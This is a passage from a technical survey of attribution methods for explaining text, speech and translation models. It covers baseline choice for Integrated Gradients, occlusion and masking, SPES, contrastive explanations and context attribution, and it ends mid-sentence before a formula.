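Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the model's output is close to zero, so that the attribution scores divide up the output itself. They add that the baseline should also contain no signal. Someone could alter a picture of a microscope very slightly so that a network's output for "elephant" is zero, but if that picture were the baseline, the attributions would partly reflect its contents.

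The near-zero rule can fail when there are only two classes. If f is the probability that a review is positive, an output near 0 is a confident negative prediction, and the neutral value is 0.5. Users can avoid this problem by applying the attribution method to the difference between the two classes' logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. That difference is 0 when the model assigns both classes equal probability.

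For text, Sundararajan and colleagues replace each embedding with a vector of zeros. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector represents the extreme case of an unimportant word. They admit that this vector is not a valid input, whereas a black image is. The argument is also weaker for BERT, which rescales the sum of the word and position vectors before the first layer, so that layer receives a full-sized vector even when the word vector is all zeros.

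Users can instead fill the baseline with the embedding of a special token, such as the padding, unknown-word or mask token, or with the average of all embeddings. Sinha Roy and Kundu, who proposed Uniform Discretized IG, measured a model's output for baselines of only mask tokens or only padding tokens.

| Baseline | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
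| Padding | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |
| Mask | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

They suggest that training may change the padding token's embedding, while the mask token is trained to represent any missing word and so isn't biased towards particular words. For texts of 25 tokens or more, the mask baseline's output is much closer to zero than the padding baseline's. For a single token, the two outputs are almost the same, so a baseline that is neutral for a long review may not be neutral for a two-word one. The outputs are too large to be probabilities. If they are logits for one class, an output of 0.05 is neutral only if the other class has about the same logit.

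Aghababaei and colleagues came to a different conclusion with their RoBERTa-based model of agency. They compared zero, mask, padding and average embeddings as baselines for IG, measuring how much the output changed when they removed the top-scoring words and when they kept only those words. The mask token was consistently the worst baseline, by a small but statistically significant margin. The other three performed about equally well.

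They chose the vector of zeros, partly because it kept the model's output closest to zero at almost every text length. This criterion suits their model, which gives positive scores for high agency and negative scores for its opposite, so 0 is neutral. The mask token's one advantage was that its scores added up most accurately. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the best baseline may vary between models. Users can easily check this by measuring the output at each candidate baseline, which takes one run of the model.

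Many language models that generate text have no mask token. Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest using zeros or the padding token instead. Some of these models have no padding token either, and software often substitutes the end-of-document marker. This marker represents missing information poorly, because the model has learned that the text after it is unrelated to the text before it.

Perturbation methods can also delete a word instead of replacing it. IG can't do this because its path needs a baseline of the same length as the input. Deletion avoids unfamiliar tokens, but it moves every later word one position earlier and often leaves an ungrammatical sentence.

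### Filling the gap with likely words

Deleting or replacing a word can make a sentence ungrammatical, and a classifier might react to the bad grammar instead of the missing word. *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of a classifier that labels all ungrammatical text as negative. It correctly labels "It's a masterpiece." as positive, but deleting "masterpiece" or replacing it with the unknown-word token changes the label to negative. Many other words in a positive sentence would look important for the same reason, but these changes wouldn't affect the label of a negative sentence.

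They therefore replace the word with words that a language model considers likely in that place, and average the classifier's outputs:

f(x without word i) ≈ Σ p(w | rest) · f(rest with w)

The sum runs over possible words w, and "rest" is the text without word i. The score is f(x) minus this average. In the review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", BERT replaced "forced" with "familiar" nine times in 100 samples, "warm" four times, "cold" three times and "beautiful" twice. The classifier's probability of negative stayed close to 1 with "familiar" or "cold", but fell below 0.001 with "warm" or "beautiful".

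Deletion and the gradient methods had not given "forced" a high score. The substitutions also showed that the classifier behaves oddly, since most readers would still find "beautiful, familiar and thoroughly condescending" negative.

Harbecke and Alt then measured how closely their scores matched those from simpler kinds of occlusion. Each number is the average correlation within a text.

| Task | Deletion | Unknown-word token |
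|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Is the sentence grammatical? | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The correlation is lowest for grammar, probably because deleting a word often breaks a sentence's grammar while a likely replacement tends to preserve it. The choice of replacement therefore matters a great deal, but we can't tell from these correlations which choice is best. Harbecke and Alt acknowledge that no general test of explanations exists.

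*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) proposed almost the same method but compared log-odds, log₂(p / (1 − p)), instead of probabilities. Its example is "It's also, clearly, great fun.", which a classifier rates as positive with probability 0.979. Replacing the second comma with padding lowers this to 0.890, so the comma gets a score of about 2.5 on the log-odds scale. Averaging over BERT's suggested replacements instead nearly removes the effect. Replacing the comma with "a" still gives 0.977. Replacing it with "not" gives only 0.457, but BERT assigns "not" a probability of just 0.002 in that position, so it barely affects the average.

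The method is slow because any of the more than 30,000 tokens in BERT's vocabulary could replace each word, so Kim and colleagues keep only those with a probability above 0.00001. They compared the method with "zero erasure", which replaces words with the padding token (number zero in the vocabulary), not a vector of zeros. In 500 explanations, words that people had labelled as neutral got an average score of 0.053 when replaced with likely words and 0.175 when replaced with padding. This is only limited evidence that the method is better, because a method that gave all words smaller scores would also do well on this measure.

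They did not test the mask token, arguing that it never appears in the final classifier's training. BERT learns to handle masks in its first stage of training, but later training on labelled reviews may change how it responds to them. This may be one reason results with the mask token differ so much between studies.

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, found a more serious problem with using likely words. The average includes the original word. If the language model gives that word a probability of p, the score is

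(1 − p) · [f(x) − average output with the other words]

Outputs are probabilities, so the difference in brackets is at most 1 and the score is at most 1 − p. In "it is a good stepping stone for director Sprecher", BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.979, so its score is at most about 0.02 for any classifier. This limit does not apply exactly to log-odds, but Pham and colleagues found that such words also scored close to zero on that scale. The scores stayed close to zero all three times they randomised the weights of the classifier's last layer.

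Whether this is a fault depends on the user's question. Harbecke and Alt interpret the score as the value of the information a word adds to its context, and "stepping" adds almost nothing to "a good … stone for director Sprecher". But a developer cannot use this score to find out whether the classifier relies on "stepping".

Kim and colleagues reported that replacing words with likely ones gave better explanations. Pham and colleagues reproduced this result, then changed how the test removed words. Both versions of the test remove the top-scoring 20% of words one at a time and measure the area under the curve of the classifier's output, so lower numbers are better. The columns show how each attribution method removes words.

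| How the test removes words | Likely words | Padding | Unknown-word token | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes them | 0.4732 | 0.4374 | 0.4464 | 0.4241 |
| Replaces them with BERT's top suggestion | 0.4922 | 0.4970 | 0.5047 | 0.5065 |

The best method in the first row is the worst in the second, and vice versa. Each test favours the attribution method that removes words the same way the test does, so neither test can show which method is better. On four other measures, including agreement with human annotators, Pham and colleagues found no evidence that replacing words with likely ones was better than deleting them.

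Filling the gaps with BERT's suggestions did help when many words were missing at once. LIME removes about half of the words in each variant on average, and replacing them with BERT's top suggestions consistently improved LIME on tests that retrain the classifier, but not its agreement with human annotators. The number of missing words plausibly matters because a 20-word sentence is usually still readable without one word, but not without ten.

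Users can also choose the replacements themselves. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* explains why a model gives golf as a hobby for "Dave", a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida. Its baselines include "Sarah", "doctor" and "Seattle", as well as a random selection of common first names. The score for the city is then easy to interpret because it compares Palm Coast with Seattle. It would probably be different if the baseline were Miami.

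Changing one detail at a time can still produce odd inputs, such as "Palm Coast, WA" or a Dave whose pronoun is "her". The paper therefore suggests changing the city together with the state, and the name together with the pronoun. The user then gets one score for each pair and can no longer separate the effects of the two words in it.

### Silence, noise and average sound

A baseline of zeros is silence in a raw waveform, but in a normalised spectrogram it is average sound, a steady hiss. Suppose a frequency band has an average level of −40 decibels in the training recordings, with a standard deviation of 10, and silence is −80. Normalisation subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, so the average level becomes 0 and silence becomes −4.

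The choice of baseline can reverse the sign of a score, as in the example with the inputs 3 and 2. A sound at −60 decibels has a normalised value of −2, which is below the average baseline and above the silent one. If the gradient is positive along both paths, IG gives this sound a negative score with the average baseline and a positive score with the silent one.

The baseline also determines which intermediate sounds the model receives along IG's path:

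| Baseline | Halfway along the path | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Silence in a waveform | the same recording at half the amplitude | the model may treat silence as evidence |
| Average level in a spectrogram | the same recording with half the contrast | sounds at the average level score 0 |
| Noise | the recording mixed with noise | the noise may resemble one of the classes |
| A neutral recording | two recordings at once | the content of the second recording affects the scores |

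Noise is a risky baseline when it resembles one of the classes. UrbanSound8K, a collection of city noises, has a class for air conditioners, and a steady hiss could look like strong evidence for it. A neutral recording allows more specific comparisons. To explain why a model classifies a sentence as angry, a user could compare the recording with a calm reading by the same speaker. The two readings would have different timing, so the user would need to align them first. Otherwise, IG would compare a vowel in one with a consonant in the other.

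*Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening* measured how much the choice of filling matters for a model that detects singing. The researchers divided excerpts of about 1.6 seconds into ten segments, by time or by frequency, and used SLIME to find the three most influential. They filled the hidden segments with zeros, the lowest value in the dataset, the lowest value in the excerpt, the excerpt's average, or random noise.

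The explanations overlapped very little. For six of the eight excerpts, no segment ranked in the top three with all five fillings. The researchers used 70,000 variants per explanation to keep random variation low, so the choice of filling probably caused most of the disagreement. Using ground-truth labels, they selected the excerpt's average as the best filling for explanations over time. They grouped zeros with the "near silent" fillings, but the model takes normalised spectrograms. If they inserted the zeros after normalisation, the zeros represented average sound rather than silence.

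Silence is nevertheless a common choice for speech. *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features* (2023) cites earlier work that applied LIME to phonemes and hid them by setting the signal to zero. *Quantifying Consonant Contributions to Word Intelligibility via Acoustic Masking* (2026) takes words that a speech recogniser transcribes correctly, silences one consonant at a time and checks whether the recogniser still gets the word right.

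The paper aims to find which consonants matter most for being understood. It notes that silencing a consonant removes more information than mispronouncing it would, since someone who mispronounces a "t" usually still makes a similar sound. The paper therefore treats its results as upper limits on each consonant's contribution. This assumes that silence only removes information, but silence can also add some. Phoneticians have long known that a short gap after the "s" in "slit" can make listeners hear "split", because a "p" begins with a moment of silence.

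Other ways of hiding speech also have side effects. *Exploratory Evaluation of Speech Content Masking* (2024) hides words by covering them with speech-shaped noise, cutting them out or playing them backwards. It warns that all three methods can disrupt the normal structure of a sentence, which may cause a recogniser with a built-in language model to transcribe it wrongly.

The most direct evidence that silence is not neutral comes from Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues (2026) in *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words*. They used 300 videos to study nine models that caption videos with sound. After a model had written a caption, they replaced the soundtrack with silence, kept the caption's earlier words fixed and recalculated the logit of each relevant word. They separated words for the source of a sound, such as "baby", from words for the sound itself, such as "crying".

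If silence simply removed the evidence in the soundtrack, these logits should fall. In seven of the models they mostly did. But in both versions of the model MiniCPM-o, they rose on average:

| Change in the average logit after silencing the sound | Source ("baby") | Sound ("crying") |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | +0.32 | +0.59 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | +1.20 | +2.98 |
| VideoLLaMA2.1-7B-AV, for comparison | −1.22 | −2.04 |

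An occlusion score based on these logits would suggest that the sound of crying counted against the word "crying". But a separate analysis, which traced each logit back to the positions the model used, found that the audio supported these words on average in both MiniCPM-o models. Replacing both the sound and the picture in version 4.5 raised the median logit even further, from 106.75 to 129.38.

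These results do not show that silence made the words more likely. A word's probability depends on how its logit compares with the others, so if silence raised all the logits equally, the probabilities would stay the same. A better test would measure the difference between the word's logit and that of the next most likely word. Users who calculate occlusion scores from a single logit cannot tell whether a rise is general or specific to that word.

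### Averaging over many baselines

One way to address the blind spot is to average the scores from many baselines. Sturmfels and colleagues consider several baselines for images. The image furthest from the original in pixel values has no blind spot, but it contains a lot of information about the original, like a photographic negative. Using a blurred copy tends to give fine detail higher scores, because blurring hardly changes pixels that resemble their neighbours. Random noise will match some pixels by chance, but averaging over many random images evens this out.

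They also discuss expected gradients, a variant of IG that draws its baselines from the training data:

φᵢ(x) = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

Each term in the average uses a new training example x′ and a random position α, between 0 and 1, along the path. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for x and its average output for the training data. This comparison is sensible for many purposes because it explains how the input differs from a typical one.

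The main drawback of averaging over baselines is the extra computation. The sum of the scores needs more samples to converge than in IG, because the average runs over both baselines and points on the path. Averaging also does not fully remove the blind spot. In a linear model, averaging over many baselines gives the same scores as using their average as a single baseline. If each token's training values average 2.5, the input (3, 2) again gets 0.5 and −0.5, and a token with a value of 2.5 gets 0.

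The user still has to choose which baselines to average over, and Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether averaging merely postpones the problem. Their tests on 1,000 images did not identify a best choice. The blurred baseline did particularly well when the test removed pixels by blurring them, and Pham and colleagues found the same bias with text.

Drawing baselines from data is harder for language than for images. Two reviews rarely have the same length, and there is no reason to compare their fifth words with each other. For speech, recordings of background noise from the same microphone could serve as baselines. They would be more realistic than digital silence and would not introduce a second voice.

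### Training a model to read a mask

The other approach is to change the model so that it has a genuine way to represent missing information. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, do this with Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. It is a masked diffusion model, a type of model that learns to restore hidden text. Training repeats three steps:

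1. Pick a masking rate t between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each token with the mask token with probability t.
3. Train the model to predict the original tokens at the masked positions.

The masking rate varies, so the model learns from texts with a few gaps and from texts that are almost entirely masked. Madsen and colleagues describe the result as a trained representation of "no information at this position". BERT's original training masks only part of each text, so a fully masked sentence is much less like the inputs BERT was trained on.

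This changes how to interpret the scores of predictable words. An ideal model of this kind would treat a mask as an average over the words that could stand there, weighted by how likely they are, which is the average Harbecke and Alt calculate with a separate language model. "Stepping" would still get a score close to zero, but because the model being explained could predict the word from its context. With a separate language model, a score near zero may only reflect what BERT can predict.

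The training helps occlusion and Shapley values most, since they use only real masks. IG also computes gradients at vectors between the mask and the word, which the model does not receive in training.

It is hard to tell how much training with masking reduces a model's performance. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. But it also has a module that links its outputs to human-readable concepts, so any loss in performance may have little to do with masking. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* describes a method that takes less computing power, in which words are masked at random while an existing model is fine-tuned for a task. The same method may work for speech models such as wav2vec2, which learn by filling in masked stretches of sound. These methods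 don't help explain a model that is already in use, because retraining would produce a different model.

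## How is one word of a transcript or an answer traced back to its causes?

A classifier returns one label, but a speech recogniser or language model generates its output one token at a time, and each token depends on both the input and the tokens before it. Before applying an attribution method, the user must decide which part of the output to explain and what happens to the earlier tokens when the input changes.

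The target can be a single token, a word or the whole text. A longer target is usually scored by its log-probability, the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* applies Shapley values to the hobbies that a model gives Dave, the lawyer from Palm Coast. Palm Coast scores 1.08 for golfing, −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking. Shapley values add up across targets, so its score for the three words together is −0.07. Someone who saw only this total would wrongly conclude that the city hardly mattered.

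The simplest way to handle the earlier tokens is to keep them fixed. The user hides part of the input, gives the model its own original words up to the target, and records the target's new probability. This measures only the direct effect of the hidden part. For example, a speech recogniser that has already written "ten" may predict "years" without using the audio of "years". Hiding the audio of "ten" won't change that prediction, because the written "ten" is still there.

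Alternatively, the model can write the whole text again. This also captures indirect effects, but its words may differ or move, so the user needs a rule for deciding whether the original word is still there.

### Masking sound until the transcript changes

Bubble Noise, which Michael Mandel introduced in 2016, adds white noise to a spectrogram but makes it weaker inside randomly placed ellipses, the "bubbles". The recogniser transcribes many copies made this way, and the method records whether each word changed. A cell's score for a word comes from the correlation between the amount of noise in that cell and whether the word changed.

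A yes-or-no record loses information because a word whose probability drops from 0.99 to 0.6 may still count as unchanged. In *SPES*, Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2024) also criticise the bubbles' uniform size and shape, which ignore the structure of speech sounds.

Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023), in *Explanations for Automatic Speech Recognition*, look for a small part of the recording that is enough to produce the transcript. They divide the recording into frames of 512 samples, or 32 milliseconds, and silence random frames in each of 100 copies. They rank the frames by how strongly silencing them is associated with a changed transcript. Then they start from silence and restore frames in order of rank until the transcript counts as unchanged.

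Under their strict rule, the new transcript counts as unchanged only if every word is the same. Under their lenient rule, it only has to be similar in meaning, as measured by a version of BERT.

One of their ranking methods, Causal, accounts for redundant evidence. It gives each stretch of sound a responsibility of 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other stretches that must be hidden before hiding this one changes the result. In the complaint example, hiding "refund" or "broken" changes the result only if the other is already hidden, so k = 1 and each word gets ½, whereas occlusion gives both 0.

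Wu and colleagues tested three recognisers on 100 recordings. With the strict rule, Causal's explanations contained 92% of the frames on average. Explanations from their preferred combination, a ranking method from software testing with the lenient rule, contained 56%. On average, 74% of the frames in an explanation for one recogniser also appeared in the explanations for the others. But two random selections of 56% of the frames would share about 56%, so the agreement is weaker than it looks. Each explanation is also for the whole transcript, so it can't show which sound produced which word.

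### SPES, step by step

SPES explains each token separately and scores both the recording and the earlier text:

1. Divide the spectrogram into patches of neighbouring cells with similar energy, so that patches tend to follow the outlines of sounds. Do this three times, with 400, 500 and 600 patches per second. A second of sound has 100 frames and 80 frequency bands, so a patch has about 13 to 20 cells.
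2. Hide each patch with probability 0.5 by setting its cells to 0, which is the recording's average level after normalisation. Make 20,000 masked copies in this way.
3. For each copy, keep the earlier tokens fixed and compare the model's new probabilities for the next token, p′, with the original ones, p. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p(v) · log(p(v)/p′(v)), where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary.
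4. Score each cell by the average divergence over the copies that hid it.
5. Leave the recording intact and replace the embeddings of randomly chosen earlier tokens with zeros, each with probability 0.4. Repeat this 2,000 times and average the divergences in the same way.

In recordings longer than 7.5 seconds, the number of patches stops growing and the patches become larger, because more patches would create too many combinations for 20,000 copies to cover.

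A simpler version of step 3 would measure only how far the target's own probability falls. Suppose the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and masking changes these to 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The first token's probability doesn't change, but the KL divergence is 0.22 because the other two probabilities have swapped. But KL divergence is never negative, so if hiding a cough raises the correct word's probability from 0.6 to 0.9, the cough gets a positive score, just as useful speech would.

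Fucci and colleagues tested SPES by removing the top-scoring cells in steps of 5%. For recognition, they measured the area under the curve of the word error rate, so a higher number means the transcript deteriorated sooner. For translation, they used a measure of quality instead, so a lower number is better. "Size" measures how much of the spectrogram has high scores.

| Method | Recognition, deletion (higher is better) | Recognition, size (lower is better) | Translation into German, deletion (lower is better) |
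|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding single cells | 71.39 | 47.85 | 8.79 |
| Bubble Noise | 65.02 | 36.92 | 10.85 |
| SPES | 92.54 | 29.71 | 2.34 |
| SPES with one patch size | 92.22 | 29.94 | 2.49 |
| SPES with a fixed number of patches | 92.37 | 30.45 | 2.35 |
| SPES with a regular grid | 90.73 | 33.31 | 2.84 |
| SPES with the target's probability instead of KL | 87.44 | 29.85 | 4.76 |

Fucci and colleagues conclude that following the shapes of sounds is crucial, but their results suggest that grouping cells matters much more than the shape of the groups. Going from single cells to a regular grid raised the recognition score by about 19 points, while replacing the grid with patches that follow the energy added less than 2. The large gain from grouping makes sense because a recogniser can often fill in a single missing cell from its neighbours.

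Bubble Noise is slower, so it used 1,000 masked copies and SPES used 20,000, which made their running times about equal. SPES was still ahead when both used 1,000 copies, scoring 75.22, or 79.71 with larger patches. However, the test removes cells by setting them to the average level, which SPES also does but Bubble Noise does not. In tests on text, Pham and colleagues found that a method has an advantage when it removes input the same way the test does.

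SPES takes a lot of computation, and its running time grows with the square of the recording's length. Using the attention weights between the text and the recording instead would take much less, since the model computes them anyway, but researchers dispute their faithfulness.

Among earlier tokens, the one just before the target and the marker that starts the text usually had the highest scores. Closing brackets were an exception. For 87.6% of those in German translations, a token further back had the highest score, most often the opening bracket. The spectrogram maps for punctuation were scattered, as expected, since punctuation isn't pronounced. The map for "years" was also scattered, probably because the model can often predict the word from a number before it.

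SPES cannot show directly whether the recording or the text mattered more for a token, because it rescales each set of scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This removes any difference in their overall size. A user who wants to compare the recording's influence with the text's can use the KL divergences from before the rescaling.

### Which sounds a recogniser relies on

In *Echoes of Phonetics*, Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2025) applied SPES to 2,191 recordings of read sentences that a recogniser had transcribed without errors. They kept the highest-scoring 3% of cells in each map and checked how often these included the frequencies that phoneticians consider important.

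For vowels, the top cells included the first formant in 71% of cases for men and 65% for women, and the second formant in 74% and 72%. They included the third formant in about 47% of cases and the fourth in 29%. People also identify vowels mainly by the first two formants. For hissing sounds such as "s" and "sh", the top cells included the strongest frequency in 49% to 76% of cases, but for "f", "v" and the two "th" sounds, whose energy is more spread out, the range was only 8% to 29%. For consonants such as "t" and "k", the maps highlighted the burst of air more than the closure before it.

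Some of this may come from how SPES masks sounds. It sets each masked cell to the average level, which changes loud cells, such as those in formants, much more than cells already near the average. But masking also changes closures, because they are nearly silent, and their scores were still low. This makes it more likely that the recogniser relies on the burst.

### Why this word and not another?

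An ordinary attribution mixes all the reasons for a word. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the example "Can you stop the dog from", which the language model GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary methods usually give the highest score to the last word, "from", because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing". This doesn't explain why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking".

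A contrastive attribution explains the difference between the target and a chosen alternative, called the foil. For gradient times input, the score of a token with embedding xᵢ is

xᵢ · ∂[q(target) − q(foil)]/∂xᵢ

where q is the model's output for a word, for example its logit. This is the token's ordinary score for the target minus its ordinary score for the foil. Suppose "from" scores 2.0 for both "barking" and "crying", while "dog" scores 1.5 for "barking" and 0.2 for "crying". The contrastive score is 0 for "from" and 1.3 for "dog". In Yin and Neubig's example, the contrast with "crying" highlights "dog", and the contrast with "walking" highlights "stop".

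Yin and Neubig tested the idea on pairs of sentences such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself", where one earlier word determines which version is correct. Contrastive scores generally ranked that word higher than ordinary scores did, and ordinary scores were sometimes no better than random ones. The advantage tended to be larger when the earlier word was further from the target.

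They also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to predict which of two words GPT-2 had preferred, and collected 4,000 answers.

| Explanation shown | Correct predictions | Explanations rated useful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | – |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.6% | 63.9% |
| Occlusion | 63.1% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive occlusion | 64.6% | 64.9% |

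Contrastive explanations helped significantly more than ordinary ones, but the gain was under 2 points. For occlusion, the share of explanations students found useful rose by 18 points while their accuracy rose by only 1.5 points, so their ratings would have been a poor guide to how much the explanations helped.

In *The Unheard Alternative*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) adapted SPES to bring contrastive attribution to speech. They studied translations of sentences such as "I was curious" into languages where the adjective's form depends on the speaker's gender. In Italian, a woman is "curiosa" and a man is "curioso".

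They found that subtracting probabilities works badly when the model strongly prefers the target t to the foil f. They therefore replaced the difference score with a relative score, where p′ is a probability after masking:

difference = [p(t) − p′(t)] − [p(f) − p′(f)]

relative = p(t)/[p(t) + p(f)] − p′(t)/[p′(t) + p′(f)]

Suppose the model gives "curiosa" a probability of 0.90 and "curioso" 0.01. Hiding the sound of "curious" makes both words ten times less likely, while hiding a cue to the speaker's gender makes them almost equally likely.

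| What is hidden | "curiosa" | "curioso" | Difference score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.01 | – | – |
| The word "curious" | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.80 | 0 |
| A cue to gender | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.44 |

The difference score doesn't distinguish between these cases, even though only the second is related to gender. In translations into French, maps based on the difference score had a correlation of 0.93 with non-contrastive maps, compared with 0.33 for maps based on the relative score.

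Subtracting probabilities causes this problem, and contrastive scores based on logits avoid it. A difference in logits depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities. Hiding "curious" leaves this ratio at 90 to 1, so the score is 0 again.

Conti and colleagues also had to compare whole words, although the model writes pieces of words, called tokens. The comparison can go wrong when one word is the beginning of another, as with Italian "professore" and "professoressa", so they count a sequence of tokens as a word only if the next token starts a new word or is punctuation.

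To test the maps, they deleted the highest-scoring cells and had the model translate again. With the difference score, deleting 2% of the cells left fewer than 20% of translations with either the feminine or the masculine form of the word, so the deletions had mostly destroyed the word itself. With the relative score, more than 30% of translations still had one of the two forms after 20% of the cells were deleted. Among the translations that kept one of the forms, deleting 5% of the cells changed over 70% of feminine words to masculine. The share of masculine words that became feminine levelled off at around 30%.

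### How a translation model chooses the speaker's gender

*Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) used the relative score to find which parts of a voice influence this choice in translations into Spanish, French and Italian. The paper's main model got 77% to 81% of feminine words right and 91% to 94% of masculine ones.

They first measured the model's preference without sound by replacing the encoded recording with zeros. On average, the model gave the masculine form 74% to 81% of the combined probability of the masculine and feminine forms, although the masculine form made up only 68% to 71% of these words in the training data. The model therefore has a strong masculine default, which the sound of the voice often overrides.

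The contrastive maps scored highest between 350 and 2,500 Hz, around the first two formants, although researchers had assumed that such models recognise gender by pitch. Pitch may still matter, because nearly every deletion that changed the gender included at least one cell in the pitch range. The test by Becker and colleagues, which stretched the frequency axis, could not separate pitch from formants.

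The English word with the highest score was most often "I". It ranked first in 36% to 46% of the examples where deleting top-scoring cells changed the gender, compared with 25% to 33% of all examples. Conti and colleagues conclude that the model uses "I" to link the adjective to the speaker, much as a text translator uses "she" or "he". In a second group of models, which chose the right gender less often, "I" and related words such as "my" ranked first in only 15% to 20% of the examples where the gender changed.

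A simpler explanation is that "I" may score highly because it is a good sample of the voice, whatever it means. "I" begins with an open vowel, and *Echoes of Phonetics* found that SPES maps matched the formants of open vowels especially well. This could be tested with other words that have the same vowel, such as "time" or "like", which should often score as highly if the explanation is right.

The masculine default also complicates the deletion test. In the main model, deletions of up to 20% changed 52% to 67% of feminine words but only 19% to 25% of masculine ones. If the model defaults to the masculine whenever the voice is unclear, many kinds of damage to the input could turn a feminine word into a masculine one. Deleting the same number of random or loud cells would show how much of the effect depends on the cells the map highlights.

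### From an answer back to the prompt

When a language model answers a question about a long document, users want to know which passages led to the answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls finding these passages context attribution and distinguishes two kinds of citation. A corroborative citation points to a passage that supports the model's statement, while a contributive citation points to one that caused the model to make it. If a model misreads a sentence and says something false, the document may contain nothing that supports the statement, but a contributive method should still find the misread sentence.

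Their method, also called ContextCite, keeps the answer fixed and removes random sentences from the document. For each shortened document, it calculates the probability p of the original answer. It then fits a linear formula:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is 1 if the document still contains sentence i and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is that sentence's score. This method is similar to LIME, but it weights all variants equally, and its fit includes a penalty that sets most scores to exactly 0.

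The penalty lets the method work with fewer measurements than there are sentences to score. In one example, ContextCite explained an answer about the weather in Antarctica using 32 shortened versions of a 98-sentence document. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 scores from 32 measurements. The penalty makes this possible when only a few sentences affect the answer, which was usually the case in the question-answering and summarisation data that Cohen-Wang and colleagues examined.

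The scores have been used to help a model check its own statements, to remove irrelevant passages before asking a question again, and to find text that an attacker had planted in a document. Low scores throughout the context suggest that the model answered from memory.

*AttriBoT* (2024) describes ContextCite as an approximation to leave-one-out attribution, which is occlusion with one passage removed at a time. Their scores can differ when a document repeats information, because leave-one-out gives redundant sentences a score of 0, while ContextCite's linear formula can divide the credit between them. *AttriBoT* reduces the computation leave-one-out requires, for example by using a smaller model to discard passages that are unlikely to matter before running the large model on the rest.

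*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, a method that reduces the computation further by learning from many examples. Each layer of a transformer computes several sets of attention weights, one for each "head". AT2 learns a coefficient for every head so that the weighted sum of their attention predicts the effect of removing a passage. After training, which requires many removals, AT2 can attribute a new answer without removing anything. It performed about as well as methods that remove passages anew for every answer, while simply averaging the heads' attention was sometimes quite inaccurate.

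Many commercial models don't reveal attention weights or probabilities. For models that return only text, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) describes training a separate network to recognise which prompts and responses belong together, and a second network to pick out the prompt sentences that best match a given sentence of the response. The researchers call the result observational rather than causal. A prompt sentence can match the response without having influenced it, so the result may be closer to a corroborative citation.

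Rezaee and colleagues also compared existing methods on biographies that a model wrote from lists of facts. They checked how often one method's top sentence was among another's top two. For leave-one-out and a version of LIME that uses the model's probabilities, this happened in 63% or 76% of cases, depending on which method served as the reference. For leave-one-out and attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers, it happened in only 12% or 13%. The choice of method can therefore change which sentence a user sees as the source.

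### Following a chain of reasoning

Many models write out reasoning steps before they answer. If the user keeps those steps fixed, the prompt may seem to have little influence on the answer, because the model has already copied the relevant information into the steps. AT2 can attribute an answer to sentences in the reasoning, but the user may still want to know which part of the prompt that reasoning came from.

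*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) uses a method called CAGE to trace an answer back to the prompt through the text generated in between. For each generated token, CAGE uses an ordinary attribution method to score the prompt and the earlier output. It then sets negative scores to 0 and divides the rest by their sum, so the shares for each generated token add up to 1. To find a prompt word's influence on the answer, CAGE multiplies the shares along each path between them and adds the products.

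Suppose we ask a model, "Which language do people speak in the country whose capital is Lima?" The model writes "Peru", then "Spain", which once ruled Peru, and then the answer, "Spanish". The shares below are invented, and the other words are left out.

| Generated word | "language" | "Lima" | "Peru" | "Spain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Peru" | 0.1 | 0.9 | – | – |
| "Spain" | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | – |
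| "Spanish" | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

The direct scores for "Spanish" are 0.2 from "language" and 0 from "Lima". They leave out the influence "Lima" has through "Peru" and "Spain", where the product along the path is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.576. "Language" has three paths, whose products add up to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.424. CAGE therefore ranks "Lima" first, and the two scores add up to 1.

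If A is a square matrix with these shares, with rows of zeros for the prompt words, all the path sums come from one formula:

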